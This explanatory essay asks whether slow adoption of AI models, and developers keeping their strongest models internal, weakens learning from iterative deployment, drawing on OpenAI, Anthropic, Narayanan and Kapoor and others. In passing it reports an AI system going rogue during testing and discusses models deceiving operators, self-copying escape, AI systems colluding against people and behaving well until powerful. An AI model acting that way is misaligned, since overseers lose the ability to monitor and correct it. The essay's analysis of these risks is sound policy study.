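# Whether a gap between AI capability and deployment undermines learning from iterative deployment

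## What learning from deployment means and where the gap comes in

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, and replace them with stronger ones every few months. No developer can foresee everything people will do with a model or every mistake it will make. Some developers therefore treat release as part of their safety work. They put a model into use, watch what goes wrong, and correct it before a stronger model arrives. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. The company writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system".

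Learning from iterative deployment depends on people using the models, including for tasks where things could go wrong. There may be too little of this use, for two reasons. Models may improve faster than people and organisations adopt them, so that a successor arrives before anyone has much experience of its predecessor. Developers may also keep their strongest models for their own staff, in which case the public gains no experience of them. The question is whether people can still learn enough, soon enough, from iterative deployment under these conditions.

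### The learning loop

Developers learn from real use in eight steps: release, adoption, exposure, failure, recognition, report, fix and the next model. For example, suppose a developer releases a model that can handle a company's invoices without supervision but sometimes pays both versions when a supplier sends a corrected invoice.

Releasing the model does not by itself reveal the flaw. A company first has to adopt the model for its invoices. Besides buying a subscription, it must connect the model to the payment system, get the auditors to agree, and change how the accounts staff work. Economists use the word diffusion for the spread of a technology through an economy, including changes of this kind. Slow diffusion delays every later step in learning from deployment.

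Exposure is the amount and variety of real use in which a failure could appear. Slow adoption can mislead developers as well as delay what they learn. If ten million people use the model only to tidy up their emails, they have no exposure to the invoice flaw. A developer who looked only at the number of users would see a long clean record, but that record would cover only email.

Once a supplier has been paid twice, somebody has to recognise what went wrong. The first double payment probably looks like a clerical slip, and it may take several cases, or a bookkeeper who knows the supplier well, to trace it to the model. When few companies use the model this way, there are few cases to compare. The company then has to report the problem, and it may not bother, because a firm that has barely begun using a tool can switch it off more easily than it can write up a complaint. So when adoption is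 shallow, some lessons are lost even after a failure has occurred.

If the report does arrive, the developer can retrain the model, add a check on payments or withdraw the feature. The last step is to apply the lesson to the successor's training, its tests before release and the terms on which customers get it. The feedback lag is the time from release until a failure has occurred, someone has recognised it and the developer has made a fix. All this has to happen within the release interval, the time between one model and its successor from the same developer. If the successor comes out after six months and the double payments are discovered in the ninth, the successor will already be paying invoices when the developer starts repairing the old model.

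In that case developers still learn from deployment, but one model generation late. How much this delay matters depends on how well lessons from one model apply to the next, and OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in an interview for *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would meet this condition, since some could differ greatly from anything already in use.

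### Who learns

The discussion so far has covered what the developer learns, since only the developer can change the model (unless its files are public). But the accounts department learns too. After paying one supplier twice, it starts checking its payments every week, whether or not the developer fixes the flaw. Society adapts to AI through many such changes in habits and defences, and it can make them even when the model stays the same.

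OpenAI has long treated the two kinds of learning as distinct. Its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gave as one reason for gradual release that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and as another that society must have time to adjust. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the second reason, writing that society has to contend with each successive level of capability and that this "requires time". A developer learns faster if more people use a model sooner, but society may need calendar time, which heavier use cannot supply. Slow adoption could therefore leave the developer short of evidence while giving everyone else longer to prepare, which is one reason people who agree about how slow adoption is disagree about whether to hurry it.

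Regulators depend on what others tell them because they do not see developers' usage records and meet few failures at first hand. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI urged governments to monitor more systematically "the societal impact and diffusion of AI technologies". The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Jack Clark, who helped write the announcement, still stood by this recommendation years later, although Clark had by then become wary of giving governments powers that they would not hand back. Public reporting of failures has come slowly. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI was still working in September 2026 on a formal policy for telling the public about serious AI incidents, which governments did not yet require of it.

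### The adoption gap and the release gap

The adoption gap is the difference between what released models can do and what people and organisations use them for. The release gap is the difference between the strongest models a developer has built and the strongest it has released. These are different problems, though either can leave a developer or the public without experience.

Suppose a carmaker sells a powerful car, but its owners drive it only to the shops, so nobody finds out that the brakes overheat on long mountain descents. This car has an adoption gap, and the way to learn more about it is to get its owners to drive it in the mountains. The company also has a faster car that only its engineers drive, hard and every day, on the company's own track. That car has a release gap. Because only a few experts drive it in one place, the company can't learn how it behaves in traffic, and more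 shopping trips in the other car won't show that either.

Companies can buy access to a model and use little of what it can do. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) calls the distance between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them a "capability overhang", which is nearly the same as the adoption gap. It measures this by how much reasoning OpenAI's models did for each user, assuming that harder requests make a model reason for longer. Among people who paid for the same ChatGPT plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. The average OpenAI employee used fifteen times as much. Among monthly active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made the same point in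 January 2026, contrasting powerful capabilities with the relatively shallow way most people and companies use them (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI earns more when customers use its tools more, so it has a reason to describe light use as a problem. Its measure also compares users with one another, and OpenAI admits that it does not capture the upper limit of what the tools can do. If even heavy users stay well below that limit, the real gap is larger than sevenfold. The figures still show that paying for a model is different from using its abilities, and exposure comes from using them.

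Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a counterpart to the engineers' car. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be stronger than its best public one. Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell. It also reported that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' abilities. This makes experience from use more valuable, but only Anthropic has that experience with Model 2.

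By November the gap extended beyond one exploratory model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Failures can happen without any release, and Mills attributed some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models.

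A developer cannot simply close both gaps at once. When it releases a much stronger model, the release gap shrinks but the adoption gap grows, because the available abilities have jumped while people's habits have not yet changed. If it holds the model back, customers have time to catch up with the older one, but the release gap widens for as long as the developer keeps building.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

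OpenAI's practice grew out of its handling of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and released smaller versions first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

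This was a staged release, but the term now mostly means giving access first to a small group and widening it step by step, whereas OpenAI gave everyone access to a small model and then to larger ones. The nine months were meant to allow time for study and for the public to grow more sceptical of what it read. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), there is no standard interval between stages, and substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

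Most of what OpenAI learned in those months came from research partners rather than from use. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could be further trained to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also watched online forums for misuse and found people discussing it but nobody carrying it out. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

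That finding is weaker than it may look. Solaiman and colleagues had observed that building such tools into an existing operation "is a slow process", so nine quiet months are about what one would expect whether GPT-2 was harmless or merely new. The delay could not have lasted much longer in any case, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. OpenAI also published GPT-2 as files that anyone could download, so it could not withdraw the model in response to any misuse it found.

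That changed in June 2020, when OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) explained that it could not predict how people would use its models, and that an API felt "inherently safer" than publishing the models' files because it could adjust access later. It began with a private beta, reviewed each application before launch, and cut off harmful ones. Nine months later, *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (OpenAI, 2021) reported more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list, which it said its progress on safeguards had made possible (OpenAI, 2021).

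A developer that chooses its first users also partly determines which failures it will see. Because a staged release may not reveal every use, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral third party decide who gets early access.

The central finding of OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) is that misuse "often comes in different forms than we feared most". The company had prepared for political disinformation and malicious software, but the hundreds of people it stopped from misusing GPT-3 had a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long articles. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came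 to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk.

The same report describes lessons that OpenAI applied to later models. OpenAI at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and filtered toxic material from its training data less aggressively than it might have. It put more effort into filtering for later models, using classifiers it had developed while running the service. It also admitted responding slowly when it had no clear policy on a type of misuse.

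This is good evidence that use can teach a developer things it would not have guessed, even though it comes from the developer's own account. But these harms appeared quickly, because anyone with access could produce medical spam on the first afternoon without reorganising a business around the model. The GPT-3 record therefore supports iterative deployment best for failures that can appear with little adoption, and it leaves open how well the method works for failures like the double payments.

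### Brundage's objection

In 2025 OpenAI described its own history differently. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, might arrive. If it arrives in one leap, developers can only practise for that moment, by treating present systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". If it arrives gradually, they can learn from each system in turn. OpenAI placed GPT-2 under the first view and iterative deployment under the second. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted the passage with the harsher phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", so OpenAI seems to have reworded it at some point.

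Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected publicly. He had worked on the GPT-2 release and was first author of the 2022 report on misuse. Nolan reported that Brundage called the GPT-2 launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally "with lessons shared at each step". He wrote that none of it had rested on the idea that AGI would come as a leap.

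The 2019 documents mostly support him. Solaiman and colleagues described the plan as using findings from smaller models "to inform the actions taken with larger ones", which is close to OpenAI's present definition. One difference is that OpenAI had already trained the largest GPT-2 before it released the smallest, so what it learned could change when it released the next size but not how it built that model. In April 2026 Altman called the worry over GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

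Brundage's larger concern was the burden of proof. He read the 2025 account as preparing the ground for a rule under which worries count as alarmist until there is "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and a company should otherwise "just keep shipping". The adoption gap makes that rule riskier, because if few people have yet used a model for demanding work, there will be little evidence of danger from real use even if the model is dangerous. A developer that follows the rule would then release the next model based on a record that includes little demanding use.

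## The view that use teaches, so adoption should speed up

OpenAI's case for learning from use rests on its belief that AGI will arrive gradually. If so, each model resembles the next closely enough that its users will encounter early, milder versions of the next model's problems. The company concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It says that people who expected a sudden leap to AGI thought launching ChatGPT in 2022 harmed safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

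Gradual progress alone would not require a developer to release anything, since it could study each model privately. OpenAI therefore adds a second premise, that neither theory nor laboratory experiments can anticipate every problem. This is plausible for the failures it lists, which include misuse, social disruption and models that act against their users' intentions. A laboratory can test a model on ten thousand invoices, but it will test corrected invoices only if someone there thinks to include them. It also cannot reproduce a model's effects on a labour market.

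Besides learning from public use, OpenAI assesses models before and after release, and it wants to look for some dangerous behaviours, such as a model deceiving its operator, in secure settings before they cause harm. It also accepts that the risks of some future model may outweigh its benefits. In that case it might admit only trusted users, or release tools that the AI has developed and withhold the AI itself. Each of these restrictions would leave less public use to learn from. So the more dangerous a model looks, the more OpenAI would have to rely on controlled testing, even though the limits of that testing were its reason for releasing models.

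### From learning to wider use

The 2025 statement leaves open how quickly people should adopt each model. In its January 2026 report on the capability overhang, OpenAI warned that the overhang would not disappear on its own and urged countries to close it through wider and deeper use. By OpenAI's account, the best models in 2022 could reliably do tasks that take an expert about a minute, and by the time of the report they could do tasks that take more than thirty minutes. People's habits had changed far less, and the change varied between countries. OpenAI offers governments school programmes, training certificates and help for health ministries. Estonia has put a version of ChatGPT into every secondary school, and more than 60% of its teachers use it weekly.

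OpenAI's reasons for speeding up adoption are mostly economic. It argues that the largest gains from technologies such as the steam engine came from everyday use at scale, and that countries which move early will be ahead. It does not argue that wider use will make the next model safer. The closest it comes is in a companion post, *AI for self empowerment* (2026), which credits "a community of people exploring these tools" with finding uses that the company had not foreseen. OpenAI is referring to welcome discoveries, but people who find unforeseen uses will also find unforeseen harms. One can therefore build a safety argument from its two claims, though OpenAI does not connect them in either document.

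The simplest version of the argument is that wider adoption exposes a model's faults sooner. If a model sometimes pays invoices twice, and two thousand firms use it to pay invoices instead of twenty, some will probably notice the double payments before its successor comes out.

Faster adoption would also make AI progress more gradual for users. OpenAI's premise of gradual progress is about the models, but people learn only from the models they use. Suppose a company used a chatbot to draft emails in 2023, ignored every later release, and gave an AI agent control of its payments in 2026. It would have experienced a large jump, even if each model was only a small step from the last. If it had adopted each model as it came out, the change would have been as gradual as the releases. This is probably the best reason for a supporter of iterative deployment to want the adoption gap closed.

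Neither version supports adoption everywhere at once. The developer learns nearly everything about the flaw from the first few double payments, and the next thousand are only losses. Somebody who cared only about learning would want varied and demanding use by a modest number of closely watched customers, which is closer to a staged release than to a national programme. Rapid adoption also conflicts with the developer's power to withdraw a model, which OpenAI has treated as a safeguard since GPT-3. Withdrawal does little harm while customers are experimenting, but once a firm has dismissed the clerks who used to pay its suppliers, switching the model off is itself harmful.

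Use could also catch up with capability if developers released models less often. OpenAI proposes only faster adoption in its two January documents.

### Today's models and much stronger ones

OpenAI proposes different approaches for different levels of AI. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), it called the gap between typical use and present capability "immense". It wrote that AI at around its 2025 level "should diffuse everywhere", and that almost all deployments of it, including open-source models, should face minimal new regulation. But it said nobody should deploy superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without being able to align and control it robustly. It added that the whole field might have to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

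Much of the learning about present models comes after release, while a developer must establish control over superintelligence before deploying it. OpenAI still wants empirical study of superintelligence, but the decisive part has to happen before deployment, so it cannot come from public use.

It is unclear where one rule gives way to the other, because a smooth series of models has no natural break and OpenAI gave no measure of "today's capability levels". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which it requires safeguards even during development. If "today's" AI means whatever is current, the permission to spread AI everywhere grows with every release, but if it means the AI of November 2025, that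 permission no longer covered OpenAI's newest work by August 2026.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for the first limit or name anybody to enforce it. Their plan still departs from the reasoning of 2025, because a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before gaining any experience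 beyond each threshold.

### What the next release waits for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published conditions for moving to the next step, but neither company requires that people have used the current model enough first. One might expect such a requirement if developers make each model safe by learning from the one before.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, bars the release of any model that reaches a High capability threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and senior management accepts or rejects the advice. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* confirmed that this policy remained the foundation of the company's approach. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce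 structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help to build its successors. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had recommended 60 to 90 days, and he said the period might grow. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would include similar speed limits. The 14-day wait restricts what Anthropic's own staff and systems do with a model, and it does not depend on whether customers have used the model.

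A related proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), suggests a minimum testing period before a developer may use a model internally, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. The post also mentions the alternative of waiting until the developer has met some condition. It warns that stronger models have problems that are hard to bring out in short tests, including problems with long tasks and with many agents working together.

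So the next step may wait for safeguards, documents or a date, and none of these conditions requires a stated amount of real-world use of the previous model. Developers can still take account of what they have learned, and OpenAI says real-world use guides its research on the next generation of safety measures. But a company could meet every condition above on the day its safeguards were ready, even if hardly anyone had yet trusted the older model with demanding work. This weakens the case for speeding up adoption, because even if the lessons came sooner, the developer could still release the successor without them.

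### Exposure before safeguards

The most common complaint about iterative deployment is that it exposes the public to harms before the developer has dealt with them. In a 2023 article in The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, imagined a drug company announcing that the best way to address its drug's known safety problems was to release the drug gradually. He argued that nobody would accept this, because drug makers must first show that a product is safe and effective in trials on volunteers who have given informed consent. He wanted AI companies to meet the same requirement. He also objected that Altman had praised "gradual iterative deployment" without ever explaining how repeated release would fix anything.

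OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 answers the last objection, because the company applied what it learned to later models. The drug comparison is harder to dismiss, but it also partly supports OpenAI. Mizrahi notes that drug makers run fourth-phase trials after approval to study a treatment in a larger population over a longer time. They need these trials because earlier ones are too small and too short to show everything, and OpenAI likewise holds that laboratories can't show everything. A drug also treats a particular condition, so a trial can recruit people who have it, whereas a language model has no fixed list of uses on which to base a trial.

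Even so, the fourth phase comes after others in which the company has had to establish safety, and Mizrahi cares about this order. Volunteers in a trial have also agreed to the risk, unlike the supplier who has to sort out a double payment or the person who receives an AI-written scam. The comparison is strongest against the second half of OpenAI's case. Doctors do report side effects as prescriptions increase, but a regulator would hardly ask them to prescribe a new drug more widely to find its side effects sooner.

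David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches, made a similar complaint in The Atlantic, where he explained why he had resigned. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his view that the company, sprinting from launch to launch, was not taking the care it needed to. Robinson granted that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), but he argued that this approach stops working as AI grows more capable. He wanted AI companies to adopt the layers of backup and slow planning used at nuclear power plants, so that no single human mistake could lead to disaster.

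OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Its 2025 statement had already recommended layers of defence, citing nuclear power and aerospace as examples. Both sides therefore support layers of defence, but they disagree about when to add them. Robinson wants developers to take this care before they build more capable systems, whereas under iterative deployment they add some of the layers in response to what goes wrong.

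Robinson's own example was OpenAI's failure to stop an AI system from going rogue during testing. Public adoption could not have given warning of that system's behaviour, because the public did not have it. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes this as a wider pattern in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). In its view, rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge earlier, during development. Use of earlier models can at most hint at failures that occur before release.

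### Whether the next model resembles the last

How good these hints are depends on continuity between models. Mowshowitz accepts that progress has no single jump from useless to all-powerful, but he denies that precautions therefore carry over from one model to the next. He argues that there can be a phase change between two models, after which the old safety measures stop working or no longer match the new threats. He thinks OpenAI has already had several plausible cases, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, the company's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He expects the most important phase changes to come later, and thinks safety methods will probably fail at about the time when greater capability makes their failure more dangerous.

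OpenAI has a partial reply. It warns against assuming that present training methods will produce well-behaved models by default, and its record with GPT-3 shows that some lessons transfer from one model to the next. But it has not said how a developer would recognise in advance that a step between models is too large for lessons to transfer.

Mowshowitz nevertheless supports iterative deployment for now. He thinks making models available helps on balance, provided the developer takes proper precautions and uses what it sees partly to decide when to stop. He also distinguishes closed deployment, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers, from open deployment, in which anyone can download it. A developer can responsibly move faster with closed deployment because it has more ways to respond if something goes wrong.

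In one of his examples, an AI system may be of limited use as long as a person has to take part in every task, so removing the last need for that person can change a great deal even when the model has improved only a little. Suppose a firm's invoice model is right 97% of the time and a bookkeeper checks every payment. The next version is right 99.9% of the time, and the firm drops the check. The model's accuracy has risen by about three percentage points, but the firm has lost its protection against mistaken payments. Records from the first version would show many errors, nearly all of them caught before they did much harm, but would contain little evidence about errors that nobody was looking for. Encouraging more firms to adopt the first version would add more records of the same kind, unless some of those firms had also stopped checking.

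## The view that slow adoption gives society time to learn

OpenAI treats the gap between what its models can do and what people do with them as a problem to solve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, consider this gap normal for a new technology, and fairly safe. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies over decades while people stayed in control. If AI follows the same course, people will have years to find out what goes wrong with each use before they depend on it.

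Narayanan and Kapoor ask governments to remove some of the obstacles to adoption through training and clearer rules, since they do not want slow adoption for its own sake. They also warn against haste, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. They differ from OpenAI mainly in how much they worry about the lag in adoption.

### Four stages at different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and diffusion is the last stage, when use spreads through the economy. In Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, the example is a code editor built on a language model, and the early adopters are individuals who use it to make simple apps. A breakthrough can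 speed up invention and leave the later stages as slow as before.

Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. The gains came after factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. For generative AI, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults reported using it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

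Some lags are much easier to close than others. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A lag caused by the interface can end with one product update, so society can't count on it for time to adapt.

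They expect the longest delays where mistakes do serious harm. Of about fifty uses of prediction software to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating criminal risk, most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that developers struggle to predict how a complex model will behave outside testing. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in its own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected an infection, and this inflated its test results. The example also counts against the view that slow adoption gives society time to learn, because many hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers measured how poorly it performed.

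### Why an unused ability does little harm

The guide reduces the thesis to a causal claim: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." While no firm lets the invoice model make payments, its flaw harms nobody. Once twenty firms let it, those twenty are at risk, and they are also the ones who will discover the flaw. Harm and evidence grow together, so when no problems have been recorded, little harm has gone unnoticed. The argument requires adoption to be gradual as well as slow, because firms that all switch in the same month cannot learn from one another's losses.

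Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be gradual because organisations extend trust in steps. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This amounts to a staged release run by customers, which should catch clumsy systems but may miss one that behaves well only until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that possibility and treat deception as an engineering problem.

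Customers and regulators must also be able to trace harm to its source, because extra years help little when people cannot agree on what is going wrong. After a self-driving car crashes, people know whom to blame, and the car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. By contrast, researchers still dispute what social media feeds do to their users.

The largest exception is misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain more than attackers from the same tools. Automated programs for finding software flaws have far outperformed unaided people for years, and they became core tools of defence even though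 anyone could download them. They do not expect a painless transition. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the early years of internet worms, and Kapoor and Narayanan think schools, hospitals and power grids now face real risk.

Slow diffusion is dangerous for these institutions, because a hospital must find money and staff before it can use a new model to look for its own weaknesses. Deployment must also include a developer's own use of a model if the causal claim is to explain the incidents with unreleased models that Mills reported.

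### The speed limit on useful skill

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that useful capability cannot run far ahead of use. By playing against itself for a few hours, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next version. That took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

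Booking travel or answering customers is less dangerous than driving, but mistakes still do enough harm to make learning on the job difficult. Organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. No accounting manual would mention, for example, that one supplier always reissues its invoices in March. A model would have to learn this at the firm and learn different habits at the next one, and privacy rules may stop the developer from pooling the lessons.

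Narayanan refined the point in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation in Asterisk magazine with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He said engineers need not write a rule for every rare case because models can learn to handle them, but this learning "will often need to happen within real organizations doing real tasks". He treated the consequences of errors as a separate problem from the scarcity of data. Tools that research a question and write a report had proved more useful than agents that shop online, he said, because the agents take actions where mistakes have serious consequences.

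If he is right, a developer that wants a dependable invoice system must first deploy a less dependable one in real accounts departments. Learning from deployment would then be a technical necessity as well as a safety policy. The adoption gap would also be smaller than it appears, because a model that passes tests on invoices would not yet be able to do the job.

### Defences that grow with the problem

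To learn from slow adoption, people need problems to learn from as well as time. In a discussion with Cotra about models that might escape their operators and copy themselves, Narayanan said that society should encounter weak versions first. He would assume that every model can do this and prepare for it. If weak models spread, defenders can build measures that improve as the models do. If safety depends on preventing any spread, a single failure may release a very strong model before anyone has built up an "immune system".

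Cotra doubted that defence would keep up if AI systems worked together against people. Narayanan acknowledged that he was assuming defence would keep up and that some warning would come before it was too late. If no warning came, he thought the most likely reason would be that people had not made enough of the right measurements.

This argument fits awkwardly with the comfort Narayanan takes in slow adoption, because people build defences only against problems they encounter. Attackers adopt AI quickly, so society will probably encounter weak AI-assisted fraud before the formidable kind. Double payments are different, because a firm that skips several generations of models never sees those models' milder failures. If a developer keeps several models to itself and releases only the last, everyone misses the milder failures. Narayanan's reasoning about immunity therefore favours both releasing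 models in small steps and people actually using them.

### The restatement of November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a non-profit research organisation, STABL. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between capability and effect. Many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics score high only on potential, because both groups expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. People who defend existing professions and rules against disruption score high only on bottlenecks. STABL aims to join the few people who score high on both.

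Their emphasis has changed since 2025. They explained in the guide that they barely discussed recursive self-improvement in the original essay because they did not believe it would lead to superintelligence, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. By November 2026, measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement was the first item on their research agenda.

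They also stress that society must use the extra time to prepare. Slowing change "can buy valuable time", they write, but institutions need serious reform, and resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, is the most neglected defence. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan had written of the American government that "policy responses for resilience have been underwhelming".

### Whether skill carries over from the laboratory

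The speed limit is the weakest part of their argument. If a model could practise on games, code and simulated offices and then do well in a real accounts department, a developer could build up useful capability without any public use.

In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman summarized the normal-technology view as a prediction that there is no fast path to AI general enough to depart from the pattern of past technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge and not skimp on safety. He then suggested how believers in faster progress might reply. They could argue that coding is easier to develop in a laboratory than most skills, and that a superhuman coder may have acquired a general ability to plan and manage its work. They could also argue that AI may adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas electricity required new factories. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal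 Technology* goes further and forecasts a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years that would make the supposed limits irrelevant.

Reed (2026) gives the fullest defence of the speed limit in *The Goodhart Singularity*, named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most work the practice material does not exist. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiation but almost no records of actual negotiations, so training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary. Code is the exception because the text is the work itself. More efficient learning cannot make up for missing material, and a simulator cannot reproduce the reactions of customers whose preferences nobody yet knows. Even in software, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the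 solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a standard coding test.

Reed is persuasive about work that depends on how other people respond, though he calls part of his argument a guess. But he is arguing against the rapid arrival of superintelligence in every field, and a much smaller advance could undermine learning from deployment. A model that excels only at software, including hacking, is already ahead of public experience if the public has never used it. Reed also suggests that developers might recreate parts of the economy themselves or take over whole lines of business. Their models would then get real practice, still subject to the speed limit, but outsiders would see few of the failures.

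In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AI as Normal Technology* that the agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data and abandoned their most ambitious targets within a day. The three STABL founders see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones.

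The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their known views could have influenced the work, and they recruited collaborators who did not all share them. The experiment tests the speed limit only indirectly, because developers do AI research every day and their models can practise it without a public release. If targeted training fixes these weaknesses, which the team considers possible, models will have gained open-ended judgement without wider adoption.

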